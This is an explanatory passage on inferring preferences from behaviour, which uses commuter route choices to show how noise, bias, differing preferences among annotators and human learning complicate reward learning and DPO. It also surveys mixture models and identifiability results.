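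Sammy Martin suggests in a comment on Armstrong's essay that what people do and what they approve of often have different biases, so comparing the two may reveal them. Suppose the commuter's choices at the junction have log-odds of −1 for the ring road, but their approval when they look back on their trips has log-odds of +1. If both reflect the same preference, their biases must differ by 2. The commuter may prefer the ring road but take the bridge out of habit, or may prefer the bridge but approve of the ring road to sound sensible about saving time. Armstrong found the suggestion useful, and Martin agrees that the learner would still need some information about what counts as a bias.

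Looking inside the person could separate explanations that fit the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a very strong hand calls instead of folding. The player may want to win the money and have calculated the odds from the cards. Or the player may want to flatter the opponent by losing, and have judged from the opponent's confidence that the opponent has the better hand. If the player were a computer program, its code would show whether it was using the cards or the opponent's behaviour, and whether it called when it expected to win or to lose. This works only if we know what the variables in the code stand for, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

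Even a labelled diagram of the brain wouldn't be enough to separate preference from bias without assumptions. In *Anchoring vs taste: a model*, a buyer's price for chocolate rises from £1 to £3 either because of a number they have heard or because the chocolate contains nuts. In a human-like design, information about the nuts reaches the part that sets the price through the part that models the situation, but the number affects the price without going through that model. If the learner assumes which internal variables should count, it can call the effect of the number a bias and the liking for nuts a preference. The same assumption gives the opposite answer for an agent that behaves identically but works differently inside.

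## What if the trajectories come from many people?

Most of the trajectories so far came from a single commuter, but learners often pool records from many people. When those people want different things, their disagreement can look exactly like noise.

Suppose that in each of two cities, 60% of commuters take the ring road on any given morning and 40% take the bridge. In the divided city, each commuter always takes the same route. In the wavering city, every commuter takes the ring road on a random 60% of mornings. If the learner records one trip per commuter, the two cities produce the same data, even with a million commuters. A learner that assumes λ = 1 will infer in both cities that people prefer the ring road by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 minutes, although nobody in the divided city has that preference.

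We can tell the cities apart by observing a second trip by each commuter. Every commuter in the divided city repeats their first choice, compared with 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% in the wavering city. Seven commuters are enough to tell the cities apart with about a 1% risk of error, since that is the chance (0.52⁷) that seven wavering commuters all repeat their first choice.

A commuter in the divided city who takes the bridge today will take it again tomorrow, whereas one in the wavering city still has a 60% chance of taking the ring road tomorrow. A one-minute delay on the ring road would cut its share from 60% to 36% in the wavering city, but would hardly change it in the divided city if people there have strong preferences.

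*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives a general formula. Score each ring-road trip as +1 and each bridge trip as −1, and let τ be the variance of people's long-run average scores. Then

P(two people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = τ/2.

In the divided city, this is 48% − 0% = 48%. In the wavering city, it is 48% − 48% = 0%.

Some commuters may be indifferent between routes. Suppose 20% always take the ring road and the other 80% toss a coin. The ring road again gets 60% of trips, and 60% of commuters repeat their choice. But the same two percentages would come from a city where half the commuters take the ring road 80% of the time and the other half take it 40% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that letting people answer "no preference" reveals how common indifference is, which forced choices can't do.

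The chatbot study in which people repeated their choices 68% of the time is similarly ambiguous. The earlier estimate of θ assumed that every comparison was equally hard, but people would also repeat 68% of their choices if they had a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest.

Observing the same person repeatedly helps separate noise from differences in preference only if the person makes each choice independently. If commuters with no firm preference between two roads each pick one and keep to it all week, their data will look like data from a city where some people firmly prefer one road and the rest prefer the other.

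### More people or more trips per person?

Economists call records that follow the same people over time *panel data*, and records of different people at each point in time *repeated cross-sections*. If the ring road's share rises from 60% to 62%, a panel can show whether 2% of commuters switched to it or 6% switched to it while 4% left, but cross-sections can't.

The table shows what a learner gets from 1,000 trips collected in different ways. The standard errors are for the ring road's citywide share, in percentage points.

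| Trips recorded | Standard error, divided city | Standard error, wavering city | Can the learner tell the cities apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 commuters, one trip each | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 500 commuters, two trips each | 2.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 100 commuters, ten trips each | 4.9 | 1.5 | Yes |
| One commuter, 1,000 trips | 49 | 1.5 | Only whether this commuter wavers |

We can learn how preferences vary across the city by collecting data from more people, and which differences are noise by collecting more trips from each person. A convergence rate in the number of trajectories therefore means little unless we also know how many people they come from and how many each person contributed.

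### What a single reward function learns from a mixed population

When people have different reward functions, a learner that fits a single one has a false model, so it converges to the closest fit. Suppose a city has three equally large groups of commuters, all with λ = 1. Two groups prefer the ring road by two minutes, and the riverside group prefers the bridge by ten. The ring road gets 59% of trips, so the learner estimates a preference of 0.35 minutes for it, although the average preference is two minutes in favour of the bridge.

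The riverside group has too little influence because its members' choices don't show how strongly they prefer the bridge. The most they can do is take it every morning, and they would do that even if they preferred it by only five minutes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a minority of low-income students who care a lot about information on Pell Grants, a form of American student aid. Standard preference learning gives them too little weight for the same reason.

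Much of this research is about training language models on human comparisons. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, so the answer is a trajectory in which each state is the text so far and each action adds the next piece. The usual methods treat a person's choice between two answers as a noisily rational choice between two trajectories.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) when the people comparing answers disagree. DPO trains a language model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. With unlimited data, DPO ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Reward learning with a single reward function gives the same ranking.

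The Borda count depends on which alternatives people see. In one example, there are two equally common types of user. One type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. DPO ranks the second answer highest when the third makes up 2% of the sample and the other two are equally common, but it ranks the first answer highest when the third answer's share rises to 4%. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions won't correct the mistake.

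Shirali and colleagues also estimated the rewards of different groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appears as an alternative could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

### What information about annotators buys

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximise the average reward. Choices determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group can depend on arbitrary constants. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice. But they assume everyone has the same noise level. If one group is half as noisy as the others, its inferred rewards will be twice as large, and it will count double in the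 average.

Anonymous comparisons can't show which option has the highest average reward. The city with the riverside group produces the same single trips as a city where everyone prefers the ring road by 0.35 minutes, but the road with the highest average reward is different in each city.

This seems to conflict with *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), which proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the average preference. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the learner can ask about any combination of features, and that everyone's list of weights has the same overall size. The last assumption rules out a group that cares five times as much as the others.

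Shirali and colleagues consider two kinds of extra information. The cheaper kind is pairs of comparisons by the same person, whose identity can stay hidden. Let Δ be a person's preference for one option over another, Δ̄ its average over people, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Standard methods treat the observed share, which is the average of σ(Δ), as if it were σ(Δ̄). A better approximation is

average of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ).

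Paired answers make it possible to estimate the variance, which anonymous data can't reveal, just as second trips made it possible to tell the two cities apart. For the city with the riverside group, the corrected formula fits unlimited data best at a preference of 1.6 minutes for the bridge, near the true average of two. This fit may be hard to find, though, because a gradual search that starts from indifference first moves towards the ring road.

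The more expensive kind of information is a label from every type of user on every comparison. If three people choose independently, then

P(all choose the ring road) / P(all choose the bridge) = exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃).

So the logarithm of these odds, divided by three, is exactly the average preference. A method that uses only unanimous comparisons is therefore consistent, but it wastes a lot of data. With one commuter from each of the three groups, all three take the bridge on 1.4% of mornings and all three take the ring road on about one morning in 28,000, so the method discards the other 98.6% of mornings.

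Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any consistent loss function that trains the policy directly must discard every comparison on which people disagree. The theorem assumes that the loss depends on the answers only through the probabilities that the trained and original models give them. Direct training must therefore give up either consistency or efficient use of the data. A learner can have both by fitting a separate reward function for each type and averaging them, but it must then know or infer the types and train several models.

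In an experiment with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length texts, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward learning. But the researchers redrew the three users' answers to each comparison until all three matched, and the results don't count the discarded labels.

### Recovering several reward functions

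In a *mixture model*, the population consists of a fixed number of types, each with its own reward function. The usual way to fit it is *expectation–maximisation* (EM). The learner starts with a guess about the types and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each one. It then refits each type's rewards, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that type, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

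Longer records make it much easier to tell which type a commuter belongs to. Suppose one type takes the ring road on 90% of mornings, another takes it on 20%, and the two types are equally common. After one ring-road trip, there is an 82% chance that a commuter belongs to the 90% type. After eight ring-road trips out of ten, the chance is over 99.9%.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine EM with DPO. They warn that EM is sensitive to its starting guess and may settle on a poor answer. They also show that if each person chooses only once between two options, even data from unlimited people may not reveal the mixture. Suppose half of a city's commuters love passing parks and the other half hate it just as strongly. Every comparison between two otherwise equal routes then splits 50/50. The same would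 happen if they were divided over hills, so the learner can't tell which of the two they disagree about.

Offering three routes solves this problem. Suppose the routes pass zero, one or two parks, and half the city would travel two minutes longer to pass each park, while the other half would travel two minutes longer to avoid it. At λ = 1, the middle route gets only 12% of trips, because everyone prefers either the route with no parks or the route with two. If everyone were indifferent to parks, the middle route would get a third.

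Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that one choice per person, from three or more options, can be enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. This requires that rewards are weighted sums of features, that the options' features vary freely in every direction, that the options shown to people don't depend on their tastes, and that extreme tastes are sufficiently rare. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) finds that best-of-three choices reveal correlations between preferences that pairwise comparisons don't, and provides an efficient estimator.

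Another solution is to collect two different pairwise comparisons from each person. Ge and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of preferences, while one leaves its spread unknown. One comparison is enough if people also report whether their preference is stronger than a set threshold, and almost any threshold works.

A mixture that can be identified in principle can still be hard to learn. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each user. For the opposite personalities, models trained on three-way choices predicted preferences correctly 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on two-way choices. Models trained on plentiful data with known personalities reached 76% and 77%.

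If the options are fixed and the learner has no features to connect them, it needs longer rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person ranks options by making a noisily rational choice of the best one, then of the best remaining one, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that a mixture of k types is not identifiable from rankings of m options if m ≤ 2k − 1. Two types therefore need at least four options, and four are enough. With more types, the mixtures that cannot be identified may be rare. For example, with ten options, almost all mixtures of up to 24 types are identifiable.

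*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with four answers. Half the population ranks them ABCD and the other half BADC. If each person ranks only three of the answers, the data look the same as if the halves ranked them ABDC and BACD. Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by generating extra answers and placing them below the originals. This makes the mixture identifiable if the extra answers belong there, but in their check almost a fifth of them did not score below the originals.

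With enough varied choices from each person, the learner can estimate everyone's rewards separately, without types. Chidambaram and colleagues note that this takes at least as many different comparisons per person as there are features, which is a lot for a language model. Estimating only one or two numbers per person takes less data. For example, *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses EM to estimate each user's attentiveness from several of their annotations.

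People can also behave differently while wanting the same things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies people who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates. As with a single person, assuming the wrong discount factors can rule out the true reward. Giving each person a separate reward function would treat differences in patience as differences in preference.

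### People who change while being watched

Pooling one person's trajectories can cause the same problem if the person is still learning. An algorithm that assumes a fixed policy will treat the person's early mistakes as noise or as preferences.

Those early mistakes can be especially informative if the learner models them correctly. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of two actions that each lead to an apple or a banana. If both fruits are equally likely whichever action is taken, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. Someone still learning the odds tends to repeat an action that led to the fruit they like and avoid one that led to the other, which reveals their preference.

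In a simulated grid world with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan found that wrongly assuming the person's policy was fixed led to poor inference. After 181 trajectories, the probability assigned to the true reward function was barely above its starting value of 4%. The earliest trajectories were the most misleading. Modelling the person as learning usually gave good results, even when the model had the details of the learning process wrong.

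In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) group successive trajectories into bundles and estimate one policy per bundle. They then infer the reward from how the policy changes between bundles. Larger bundles reduce random error but mix policies from different stages of learning. If ε is the most the policy can change from one trajectory to the next, then for small ε their error bound is lowest when the bundle size is roughly proportional to 1/√ε. Recording a person for another year doesn't improve the estimate of an early policy, because the person passes through that stage only once.

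The method assumes that the person improves by small gradient steps of known size. This is reasonable for some software agents but hard to justify for people. If the method assumes steps half as large as the real ones, it will infer rewards twice as large as the real ones, because each change in the policy depends on the reward multiplied by the step size.

Tastes can change as well. *Data for IRL*, a research summary posted online, argues that learners therefore need a continuing supply of new behaviour. But a commuter who moves from the ring road to the bridge over a year may have discovered that the bridge is faster or come to enjoy the river. Both explanations can fit a record of only the roads they took equally well.
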